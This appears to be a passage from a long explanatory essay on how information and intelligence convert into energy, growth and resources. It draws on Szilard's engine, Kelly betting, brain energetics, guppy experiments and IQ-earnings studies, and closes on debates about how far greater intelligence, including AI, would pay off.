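**Unclear evidence** can mislead even an agent that updates by the rule. Pettigrew discusses a case based on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock. The hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 in a circle, and a quick look narrows the possibilities only to the true position and the two beside it. If the hand is at 1, the observer learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2, so thinks it is probably at an even number. If it is at 2, the observer learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, so thinks it is probably at an odd one. A bet on odd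 or even wins 4 if it is right and loses 6 if it is wrong. An observer who would have refused both bets before looking will always take the wrong one afterwards and lose 6.

The problem arises because the observer can't tell exactly what they have learned by looking. An observer who knew that their evidence narrowed the hand's position to 4, 1 or 2, and no further, could infer that it was at 1. Ye answers that more evidence is still better for a resolute agent, one that follows the plan that seemed best before it looked. Such an agent could at least stick to refusing both bets. This defence depends on whether it is rational to follow a plan that no longer looks best, which philosophers dispute.

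**Learning can also change the outcome.** Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it early to check that it is dry, so he can't use it when the moment comes. A gas company could similarly damage a well by testing it.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by the philosopher Schwarz, collects stranger cases. In one, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out for free who the villain is, which would spoil the novel. In another, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if left alone, and has put $1 in that box. You can read a note that gives the dollar's location, but it has only a 90% chance of being right. You will get the dollar for certain if you don't read the note, but if you do, you will follow it and get 90 cents on average.

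Bradley and Steele reply that the ending of the crime novel isn't free in Good's sense, because reading a novel when you know the villain is a different act with a different value. Good's proof assumes that the actions and their payoffs stay the same whatever the agent learns. Schwarz argues that a sound version of the proof needs several more assumptions, including that the choice to learn doesn't affect the answer, and that an action is as likely to turn out well when the agent knows the answer as when it doesn't.

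Those assumptions are reasonable for many questions about energy and materials. Reading a survey doesn't change whether there is gas under a site, or how much the gas is worth to the company that reads it. The assumptions are less safe when the information is about the agent itself, or when the only way to test a resource is to use some of it up.

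## How does information turn into energy and growth?

The 80% survey was worth 8.8 at the gas company's site, but it would be worth a different amount with other costs and prices, so there is usually no fixed exchange rate between information and resources. However, two well-understood limits depend only on the amount of information. Physics limits how much work an agent can get out of heat by knowing something, and a similar limit applies to the growth of reinvested money.

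The relevant quantity is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the uncertainty in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If someone who is right 80% of the time tells you how the coin landed, you still have 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so you have gained 0.278 bits of information. If they are right only 60% of the time, you still have 0.971 bits of uncertainty and have gained only 0.029.

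### An engine that runs on one bit

In an 1867 letter, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being at a door between a hot gas and a cold one (quoted in Parrondo, 2023, *Thermodynamics of Information*). The being could make the hot gas hotter without doing any work by letting only fast molecules into it and only slow ones out. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which no engine can run indefinitely on heat from surroundings at a single temperature.

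In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule, which made it possible to count both the information and the work. His engine runs like this:

1. A box contains one gas molecule, which bounces around and exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T.
2. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the box. In principle this takes no work.
3. The operator measures which half the molecule is in and so gains one bit.
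4. The molecule pushes the partition towards the empty half, and the operator uses the movement to lift a weight.
5. When the partition reaches the end wall, the operator takes it out. The molecule has the whole box again, and the cycle can restart.

A one-molecule gas in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. As the gas expands from half the box to the whole box, it does a total of kT ln 2 of work. The energy comes from the surroundings, as heat that the molecule absorbs through the walls while it pushes. The operator needs the measurement to know which way the partition will move, and so which side to attach the weight to.

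If the measurement is right only 80% of the time, the operator shouldn't let the partition go all the way, because after a wrong reading that would mean squeezing the molecule into no space at all, which takes unlimited work. The best plan is to stop when the side that probably holds the molecule fills 80% of the box. A correct reading then yields kT ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 kT, of work, and a wrong one takes 0.92 kT of work. The average gain is 0.193 kT, which is 0.278 times kT ln 2.

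Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Information Thermodynamics*, give the general limit:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT × I

W is the average work that the operator extracts, and ΔF is the change in the engine's own free energy, which is zero over a full cycle. I is the mutual information in natural units (nats), and one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. If the operator has no information, I is zero and the limit on work is that of the ordinary second law.

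Sagawa and Ueda describe an engine that they built with Shoichi Toyabe and others to turn information into free energy. A plastic particle 300 nanometres across circled a fixed point in water, and an electric field made its energy rise in steps along the path, like a spiral staircase. A camera checked the particle's position every 40 milliseconds. Whenever random jolts from the water had carried it near the top of a step, a computer switched the field so that it would settle on the next step up. The particle gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the field put in as work, using 0.22 natural units of information, which is 28% of the theoretical limit. If the computer took much longer than 10 milliseconds to react, the particle had already moved on, and it drifted down the staircase instead.

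### Why the second law survives

The operator of Szilard's engine ends each cycle with a record of where the molecule was, which must be erased before the next measurement. A memory holding a random bit could be in either of two states, and after the reset it is in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. To make up for this, at least kT ln 2 of heat has to go into the surroundings, and someone has to supply that energy as work. This is Landauer's principle, and the minimum work it requires exactly cancels the work gained from the engine.

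Physicists took more than a century to resolve the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025). Léon Brillouin thought the demon had to use energy to measure. Charles Bennett described a memory that could measure without using any, and argued that the energy was needed to erase the memory. In Sagawa and Ueda's more general account, the energy needed for each step depends on how the memory is built. If the memory's two states have different free energies, its designer can make the energy needed for either step as small as they like. But the two steps together always need at least kT × I, which is the most energy that the information could have provided.

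### How little a bit is worth as fuel

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so a perfect engine could use a gigabyte of information to extract about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of work. That would lift an apple by less than the width of an atom, and clearing the memory afterwards would take at least as much energy.

This can be compared with a litre of petrol in one of 1,024 identical lockers. Specifying the right locker takes 10 bits, which would be worth 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules as fuel. Burning the petrol releases about 34 million joules. A searcher without the information could still find the petrol by opening the lockers one by one, after about 512 on average, so only part of that energy is due to the information. If each locker takes 1,000 joules to open, the 10 bits save about half a million joules, some 10²⁵ times their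 value as fuel.

An agent gains energy from information mainly by using it to find and direct large stores of energy that already exist. Converting information directly into energy yields very little. The gain depends on the size of the store and on how hard it would have been to find without the information. Not all information helps. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated forager with noise added to its food sensors. The noise shortened the forager's life only past a certain threshold, so some of what it had been sensing about its food was of no use to it.

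### A gambler with a private wire

Information can be worth far more to an agent that reinvests its gains than to one that uses it for a one-off gain, such as finding a litre of petrol. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) showed this with the example of a gambler who reinvests his winnings.

Kelly's gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched, and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time. The wire then supplies one bit of information per game, and each bet doubles the gambler's money.

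Suppose instead that the wire is right a fraction q of the time and the gambler bets a fraction f of the current total. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many games, the number of doublings per game settles at:

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

Among fixed stakes, f = 2q − 1 gives the fastest long-run growth. The growth rate is then G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is the mutual information between the wire and the results.

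| Tip is right | Best stake | Doublings per round | $1 after 100 typical rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 60% of capital | 0.278 | about $230 million |
| 60% of the time | 20% of capital | 0.029 | about $7.50 |

The gambler's arithmetic is the same as that of the engine with the unreliable measurement. Betting 60% of the gambler's money multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.4, and stopping the partition at 80% multiplies the molecule's space by the same factors.

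A typical round here is one from a run in which the tips are right exactly at their stated rate, but luck can change the result a lot. With the 60% tip, the gambler needs at least 56 wins in 100 rounds to come out ahead, and has nearly a one in five chance of getting fewer. With the 80% tip, the gambler is very unlikely to lose money over 100 rounds.

The gambler also has to know how good the tip is. Someone who thinks the 60% tip is right 70% of the time will bet 40% of their money each round, and in a typical run will turn $1 into 78 cents after 100 rounds instead of $7.50. Barron and Cover, in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, proved that the growth an investor loses by acting on the wrong probabilities is at most the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far those probabilities are from the true ones. In this bet the loss equals that limit, 0.033 doublings a round,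 which is more than the growth the tip could have added.

### Is growth the right thing to maximize?

A gambler with the 80% tip could also bet everything every round. This gives the highest average result, 1.6¹⁰⁰ or about 3 × 10²⁰ dollars, but the gambler goes broke unless they win all 100 rounds, which has a chance of about 1 in 5 billion.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule was arbitrary, according to *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026). The information theorist Tom Cover defended it as the uniquely best way to invest. Samuelson's objection doesn't change how fast money grows at a given stake, but he was right that the best stake depends on the agent's goal. An agent whose utility is the number of dollars it holds after round 100 should bet everything. Kelly conceded that if the game has a fixed end, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune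 compared with being broke. He claimed only that in a game with no end, his gambler will eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed stake, and stay ahead.

### What breaks the compounding

Kelly says his result holds only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings and vary his stakes. He contrasts this with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and won't let him reinvest. After 100 weeks, this gambler has won $60 on average with the 80% tip and $20 with the 60% tip. He wins three times as much with the better tip, whereas a gambler who could reinvest would end up with about 30 million times as much.

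Few real investors turn a dollar into anything near $230 million, and one reason may be that good odds are hard to get on large bets. By the end, the gambler is staking about $140 million on a single baseball game, which no bookmaker would take at even money. Kelly notes that when the odds depend on the betting, putting more money on an outcome lowers its payout. Other people may also get the same tip, or the tipster may be found out.

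The bookmaker's cut is another problem. If a winning dollar earned only 65 cents, the 60% tip would be useless, because 0.6 × 65 is 39 cents and the gambler would lose 40 cents on average from the other bets. The 80% tip would still be worth using, but it would turn $1 into about $5,700 instead of $230 million. (In a race with several horses and a cut, Kelly's rule can even include some bets that lose on average, since they pay when the others don't.)

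Barron and Cover extended the limit from racetracks to any market with repeated, independent investments. Each bit per period can at most double the investor's wealth in that period, and it may add nothing. In their example, one stock always returns exactly what you put in, and another returns either half or three-quarters of it, with equal chances. Learning in advance which return the second stock will give is a full bit of information, but it doesn't help you, because either return is worse than the first stock's.

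### Seeds instead of dollars

Organisms also reinvest, because their offspring reproduce in turn. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) calculated the value of an environmental cue to a lineage. For example, an annual plant might live where wet and dry years are equally common. Each seed grows into a form suited to either wet or dry years, and in the simplest case, the wrong form dies without producing seeds.

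A lineage that grew only the wet form would do well until the first dry year and then go extinct. Without a forecast, its best strategy is to grow half its seeds into each form, so that half survive every year. With a perfect forecast, it can grow every seed into the right form, and all of them survive. The forecast provides 1 bit of information each year and doubles the factor by which the lineage multiplies that year, however many seeds each surviving plant leaves.

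The value can never exceed the mutual information, whatever the payoffs. For example, if a perfect forecast has two equally likely messages, a lineage without the forecast can have half its seeds act as if they had received one message and half as if they had received the other. Half the seeds then always do what an informed lineage would do, so the uninformed lineage can't fall behind by more than a factor of two per generation.

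But the value can be lower. Suppose a plant with the wrong form still leaves half as many seeds as one with the right form. The last two columns give the value of a forecast in doublings per year:

| Forecast is right | Mutual information in bits | Wrong form dies | Wrong form leaves half as many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.215 |
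| Always | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |

The weak 60% forecast keeps its full value because the plants should hedge both with and without it, shifting from an even split to 80:20. After the 80% forecast, they should all grow the favoured form, so they cannot shift any further. When mistakes are this mild, even a perfect forecast lets the plants produce only a third more offspring a year than they would with no forecast. If nine years in ten are wet, the 60% forecast is worth nothing, because the plants should all grow the wet form whatever the forecast.

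The model covers only risks that hit the whole population at once, such as drought. Predators kill only some animals, so in a large population those losses average out within each generation and hedging is less necessary.

*Information theory and adaptation* (Nemenman, 2011) adds that real organisms gain less from information because getting it uses resources, it arrives late, and they can't use all of it. Since every response takes time, information is valuable only if it helps predict the future. Some bacteria hedge against an uncertain future by having a few cells in a colony stop dividing even when no antibiotic is present, and these are the cells that survive if one appears. As of 2011, no experiment had shown whether bacteria reach the maximum growth that the theory allows.

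### Which memories pay for themselves

An agent can't always tell in advance what information will be useful, but recording everything wastes energy. Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, shows that an observer needs energy to store any information but can extract work only from the part that is relevant to the engine. At a single temperature, the observer wastes at least kT times the amount of irrelevant information.

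In Still's example, an observer of Szilard's box records which third of the box the molecule is in, although the partition is in the middle. The record requires kT ln 3 of energy, or 1.10 kT. It shows which half the molecule is in when the molecule is in the left or right third, but not when it is in the middle third. On average the observer can therefore extract at most two-thirds of kT ln 2, or 0.46 kT, and wastes at least 0.64 kT per cycle, because recording thirds gives more detail than recording halves but is less useful for extracting energy.

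Even an observer who records the right thing only breaks even at a single temperature, and could do equally well by remembering nothing. To make a profit, the observer has to store the information at a low temperature T and extract the work at a higher temperature T′. The net work is then at most:

kT′ × relevant information − kT × all stored information

A memory can therefore yield more work than it takes to store only if the relevant share of it is greater than T/T′. If the observer stores at 300 kelvin and extracts work at 400, more than three-quarters of the memory has to be relevant. Recording the correct half meets this requirement easily. Only 42% of the record of thirds is relevant, so it can yield a net gain only if the observer extracts work above about 713 kelvin. Choosing what to store to maximize the limit on net work is the problem solved by the "information bottleneck", a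 method that machine learning researchers already used to compress data while keeping what predicts some chosen quantity.

These are minimum energy requirements, and real computers and brains use far more energy per bit. A memory can also harm an agent, even when storing it takes little energy, if the agent uses it to build an overconfident model.

In *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024), Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues studied simulated engines that harvest energy from a string of 0s and 1s by predicting each symbol. An engine that gives probability p to the symbol that comes next gains kT × (ln 2 + ln p) of energy. It gains nothing if it gave that symbol a probability of 50%, and 0.47 kT if it gave it 80%. If it had ruled the symbol out, it loses an unlimited amount of energy.

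The researchers gave the engines one, two or three memory states and trained each on the first part of a 100-symbol string, choosing the design that harvested the most energy. During training, engines with more memory always harvested at least as much as those with less. On new symbols from the same source, the three-state engine performed very badly if it had trained on fewer than about 50 symbols. It had many possible situations to learn from few examples, so often only one symbol had followed a given situation in training, and the chosen design treated the other as impossible. After training on about 100 symbols, the same engine came close to the physical limit, and the larger memory was an advantage.

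So how complex a model an agent should build depends on how much evidence it has. One of the remedies that Boyd and colleagues derive is to penalize the engine for setting up extreme predictions. In the standard case, this works like adding one imaginary sighting of each symbol in every situation. An engine that has seen a 1 ten times in some situation and never a 0 would then give a 1 a probability of 11/12 instead of certainty. It gains 0.61 kT from each further 1, instead of 0.69 kT, and loses 1.79 kT if a 0 appears.

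## Has intelligence paid for itself in animals and people?

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses 20–25% of the body's resting energy, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The share is about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. The human share is even higher while the brain is growing, at about 44% in a five-year-old and 87% in a newborn.

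*The atlas of StW 573*, a study of a fossil relative of humans, gives the brain's share of resting energy use as 27.0% in people and 9.7% in chimpanzees and bonobos. Based on the study's resting totals of 1,557 and 1,370 kilocalories a day, a human brain needs about 420 kilocalories a day and a chimpanzee's about 133. A person has to find the difference every day, which is roughly the energy in three bananas. People also use more energy outside the brain. Their total use is between 400 and 820 kilocalories a day higher than that of other great apes, according to The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*.

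### How much food people get in an hour

In *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) examined how people get enough energy for this. They studied two groups closely: the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who farm small plots in Bolivia and also hunt and gather. Volunteers wore a portable breathing monitor while they dug, chopped and walked, so the researchers could measure how much energy each task used. The researchers also made tens of thousands of spot observations to learn how people spent their days. For wild apes, they estimated how much energy an animal uses in a day and assumed that it eats the same amount, since adult apes hardly store or share food. They also collected published figures on 14 hunter-gatherer societies and 22 societies of small-scale farmers.

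The chimpanzee row below uses the daily figure for a male from the supplementary tables to *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, divided by the seven to eight hours a day that great apes spend on food. The other rows are averages over the societies with data, so the columns don't multiply exactly.

| | Kilocalories per hour | Hours per day | Kilocalories per day |
|---|---|---|---|
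| Male chimpanzee | about 210–240 | 7–8 | 1,675 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 729 | 4.5 | 3,061 |
| Small-scale farmers | 2,162 | 4.1 | 7,520 |

Kraft and colleagues found that Hadza men used about 709 kilocalories a day getting food, while male apes used between 152 and 293. They had expected tools and an efficient way of walking to reduce the energy people spend on this. People were no more efficient than apes at getting food, gaining about 5 to 16 kilocalories for each one they spent, compared with about 8 to 16 for apes. But people gained energy much faster, going after foods such as meat, honey and deep-growing tubers, which take hard work to get but contain a lot of energy.

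On these figures, a hunter-gatherer needs about 35 minutes of work a day to feed one adult brain. A chimpanzee needs about the same time to feed a brain that uses a third of the energy. A 40-year-old Hadza man brings in about twice the energy he uses, and a male chimpanzee would have to forage for more than 14 hours a day to match that surplus. Much of the human surplus goes to children and pregnant or nursing women.

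The numbers in the table are rougher than they look. Researchers who watched wild chimpanzees eat have estimated a higher intake, up to about 2,900 kilocalories a day, which would be around 400 an hour. The farmers' average also depends heavily on a few societies. Only ten farming societies had hourly figures, which range from 439 to 6,834, and half are below about 1,320.

A bigger problem is that people differ from chimpanzees in much more than intelligence. They cook, which makes food easier to digest, and they can walk long distances using little energy. They also share food. Hunters often come home with nothing, so Kraft and colleagues doubt that anyone could live this way without food from companions who had caught something. The comparison shows that human traits together bring in more than enough energy to supply the brain, but not how much of that energy is due to intelligence.

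### Why most animals have small brains

Few species have evolved larger brains, even if such a brain can bring in three times as much food per hour, partly because a brain needs energy all the time. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that a starving animal can't turn its brain down to save energy, and that an interruption in the supply usually does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance. A larger brain can therefore kill an animal in a month when food is scarce, even if it would bring in more energy than it uses over an average year.

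The energy a brain uses could also go to other things. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes how an animal can fuel a bigger brain by taking in more energy overall or by having a smaller gut, perhaps because its intelligence helps it find better food. Comparisons between species suggest that growth and reproduction often suffer as well. *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles* reports that among warm-blooded animals, brains tend to be smaller where food is scarce for part of the year. It also reports that the young of large-brained species can't meet their brains' energy needs alone, so their parents have to feed them.

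Natural selection therefore faces the same choice between thinking and gathering as the forager with 100 units of energy, except that the yield is surviving offspring. For most animals, the point where more brain stops being worth the energy seems to come early. (For an adult sea squirt, it comes before the end of the brain it already has.)

Comparisons between species can't show which difference caused which, so the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies with larger and smaller brains. Because weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, the team let each pair produce at least two clutches before weighing the parents' brains. They then bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size, keeping three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. The difference in relative brain size was about 9% after two generations.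 *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6% after four.

In the first learning test, fish had to tell two symbols from four to find food, and large-brained females did better than small-brained females. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced about 19% fewer young in their first clutch. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that large-brained fish did not make up for the smaller gut by being keener to eat or digesting their food better, and that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

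The team then put both kinds of fish into six artificial streams with pike cichlids, a natural predator, and counted the survivors every week for five months. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females were 13.5% more likely to survive than small-brained ones, but that males did not benefit from larger brains. The researchers suggest that large-brained males are also more colourful, so predators may see them more easily.

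If a large-brained female has 19% fewer young in every clutch but is 13.5% more likely to live to have them, she leaves 0.81 × 1.135, or about 0.92, times as many young as a small-brained female. By this rough estimate, the larger brain is a slight disadvantage even with the predator in the stream, and would be a clear disadvantage without it. The real effect could easily be a net advantage instead, because the team measured the two effects in separate experiments, and survival over a whole life may differ from survival over five months.

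The evidence that larger brains made the guppies better learners is fairly good but not uniform. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the team's interpretation of the first test, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In later tests, larger-brained guppies were better at finding their way through a maze and at choosing mates. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, females had to learn which of two colours led to food while the experimenters switched the correct colour ten times. Brain size did not predict how well the females adopted an efficient strategy.

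### Individual reasoning or inherited knowledge?

Farmers and hunter-gatherers have the same kind of brain, yet the farmers in Kraft's sample got about three times as much food per hour. The difference must come from things like crops, tools and methods, most of which earlier generations developed. How much of the energy people control comes from each person's ability to reason, and how much from what people learn from each other?

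In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed largely by learning from one another. Some of his best evidence comes from explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper's Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers later learned to gather and grind it themselves. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers left out steps that made it safe. They ate large amounts and kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

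The explorers did not fail for lack of intelligence. They had a strong reason to solve the problem and people nearby who had solved it, but they could not have learned what was wrong with the flour from its taste or look.

To test the idea, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a stick to reach something, the chimpanzees did about as well as the children. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying someone's solution to a puzzle, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. These results suggest that young children's main advantage over apes is being much better at learning from others.

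Both kinds of evidence are open to reasonable objections. A child of two and a half is years away from an adult's reasoning ability, so the tests don't show that human adults understand physical objects no better than chimpanzees do. Human experimenters also ran the social tasks, which may have helped the children. The explorers are a poor test of what reasoning can discover, because they were a few hungry men with a few weeks to live. Somebody also had to find each step of the nardoo recipe first, even if some steps began as lucky accidents.

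The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning more credit in his 2010 paper *The cognitive niche*. He points out that hunter-gatherers use logic constantly, for instance to work out from a trail of prints which animal passed, how long ago and where it was going. In his view, intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together, and each made the others more useful. This seems more plausible than either extreme, because a chimpanzee raised among the Yandruwandha would not learn to make nardoo cakes, and a brilliant person raised alone would not invent farming.

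The two sources of success also reinforce each other. Kraft and colleagues argue that faster foraging gave people more time to teach, talk and make things in camp, which led to better ways of getting food. This is the loop in which resources improve reasoning, but it worked through whole communities and took thousands of years.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on what humanity achieves since language developed. Newton achieved more than Archimedes, they write, because he lived later and could build on more people's work. If they are right, a somewhat more intelligent agent that knows only what everyone else knows may not get far ahead. But an agent may be able to absorb much more of that shared knowledge than any person can. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker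 takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year and expected future AI systems to train on about a trillion, which would take the worker 500,000 years. Some practical skill never gets written down, though, so even a whole library of botany might not have saved the explorers.

### Test scores, income and wealth

Comparing people within one country gives a cleaner comparison, because they have similar bodies and can draw on much the same culture. But the measure is narrower, since intelligence tests cover reasoning about words, numbers and shapes, which is only part of skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

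A 2007 review by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, pooled long-running studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and recorded how they were doing years later. The correlation between test scores and education was about 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with income was only about 0.2, so differences in test scores account for roughly 4% of the variation in income. Parents' social position predicted income almost as well as test scores did.

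Wealth is even more weakly linked to intelligence. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, also from 2007, the economist Jay Zagorsky used a survey of about 7,400 middle-aged Americans. Test scores had a correlation of about 0.30 with income and about 0.16 with net worth. After he adjusted for other differences between people, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or about $3,500 to $9,200 for a gap of 15 points (one standard deviation). After similar adjustments, he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth.

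Zagorsky's adjustments may hide part of the benefit of intelligence, because they control for things like years of schooling, which intelligence affects. Someone who stays at school longer and gets a better job because they are intelligent has still gained from it. But even the unadjusted figure for wealth is low. A high income makes someone rich only if they save some of it, and wealth also depends on inheritance and luck.

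Income is also a poor measure of success in general. An able person who becomes a priest or a poet may be achieving exactly what they want. Intelligence could help with almost any goal even if no highly intelligent person cared about money. Income data are a better test of the narrower claim that intelligence helps people get resources, and they modestly support it.

### Is there a plateau among top earners?

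A single correlation can't show whether the benefit of intelligence changes as scores rise. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, investigated this using records of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Overall, men with higher wages had clearly higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

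A news release from the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests luck and social background as reasons for the plateau, and acknowledges that the result might not hold for women, other abilities or other countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish military and tax data and found no plateau. On average, men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored at about the 60th percentile of the test, those at the 90th scored at about the 68th, and those in the top 1% scored at the 80th. The slope got steeper towards the top, although the Finnish wage data hide differences within the top 1%, which might have made it look flatter.

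Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare Finland with Norway, using more than 350,000 men from each. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), average scores in both countries rose faster towards the top of the earnings range. Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. He suggested that the countries might separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try very hard in the test.

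The studies disagree less about how high top earners score than about the slope. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above the median earner. About one man in six scores at least one standard deviation above the mean, so the top earners' scores were well above average but far from exceptional.

All these graphs sort men by earnings and show their average score. To measure the returns to intelligence, we need to sort men by score and look at their average earnings. Terviö also did this, and found that average earnings rose across the whole range of scores, most steeply near the top.

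The first kind of graph can plateau while the second rises steadily. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains this with a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. In the model, early success makes later success more likely, because a first good job leads to a second. Very able people do well with or without this help, but there are few of them. Moderately able people are far more common, and some get a lucky start that carries them to the top, where they can outnumber the very able. The average ability at the top may then be no higher than it is just below, although greater ability improves everyone's chances.

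Other measures of achievement also keep rising at high scores. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of shapes and patterns held patents as inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. Among people who were in the top 1% for mathematical ability at age 13, those with higher scores went on to achieve more. The psychologist Stewart-Williams uses this evidence in *The IQ threshold hypothesis* to reject the popular idea that IQ stops mattering above 120.

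### The argument from chief executives

Barak and Edelman use data like these to argue that returns to intelligence diminish in the jobs that give people the most power. They accept that AI systems could become far better than people at processing information. But leaders of companies and countries have to plan over years and among many other people, and the authors think that events on that scale are too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much. If intelligence were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of people, about three standard deviations above the mean. They then look at Swedish men's military test scores, which run from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5:

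| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | about 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | about 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Member of parliament | 6.4 | about 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Doctor | 7.4 | about 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. *Are CEOs Born Leaders* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), a larger study with similar findings, matched nearly all male Swedish chief executives to their test results at 18. The typical head of a large company was in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability (traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take charge) and height. Chief executives stood out from other skilled professionals mainly in non-cognitive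 ability. The 2014 version put large-company chief executives in the top 0.2% for pay and found that the three traits explained less than a quarter of their extra pay.

These figures are good evidence that becoming a chief executive depends on much besides test scores, but weak evidence that returns to intelligence flatten. Suppose success and intelligence both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, about the figure Zagorsky found for income. Someone at the threshold of the top 0.2% in success is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. On average, people at that level are 0.3 × 2.9, or 0.87, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, which is almost exactly where the heads of large Swedish companies are. Yet returns never diminish in this model, because each further standard deviation of intelligence adds the same 0.3 standard deviations of expected success.

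Leaders at that level would average three standard deviations above the mean only if the correlation were about 1, so that nothing except intelligence mattered. Barak and Edelman's test is therefore too strict. The Swedish scale also couldn't show such a result, since its top score of 9 covers everyone from about 1.75 standard deviations upwards. A more direct test is whether more able chief executives do better. Adams and colleagues found that pay rose with the three traits in a nearly straight line without levelling off, though the relationship was weak.

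Barak and Edelman give a better argument in a footnote. Companies pay their chief executives enormous sums, so boards would presumably hire cleverer ones if they were worth much more. But the cleverest people may not want the job. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of them think the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money. Boards may also be bad at spotting who would do well. Both explanations are plausible, but there isn't much evidence for either.

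The line between long-term and short-term jobs is also not clear enough to support the argument. One reader replied to the essay that scientists can follow a plan for decades, while many companies mainly aim for a good next quarter. Richard Hamilton, for instance, outlined a way to prove the original Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. If research counts as long-term planning, then very high ability seems to help with some long-term planning.

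### Are people too alike to tell?

Even perfect data on chief executives would cover only the range of human intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, that this range is very narrow. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, he argued, a dull person and Einstein would be almost side by side, because their brains have the same parts and basic design, though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. If he is right, income data show the effects of small differences in intelligence, and we can learn little from them about an agent as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

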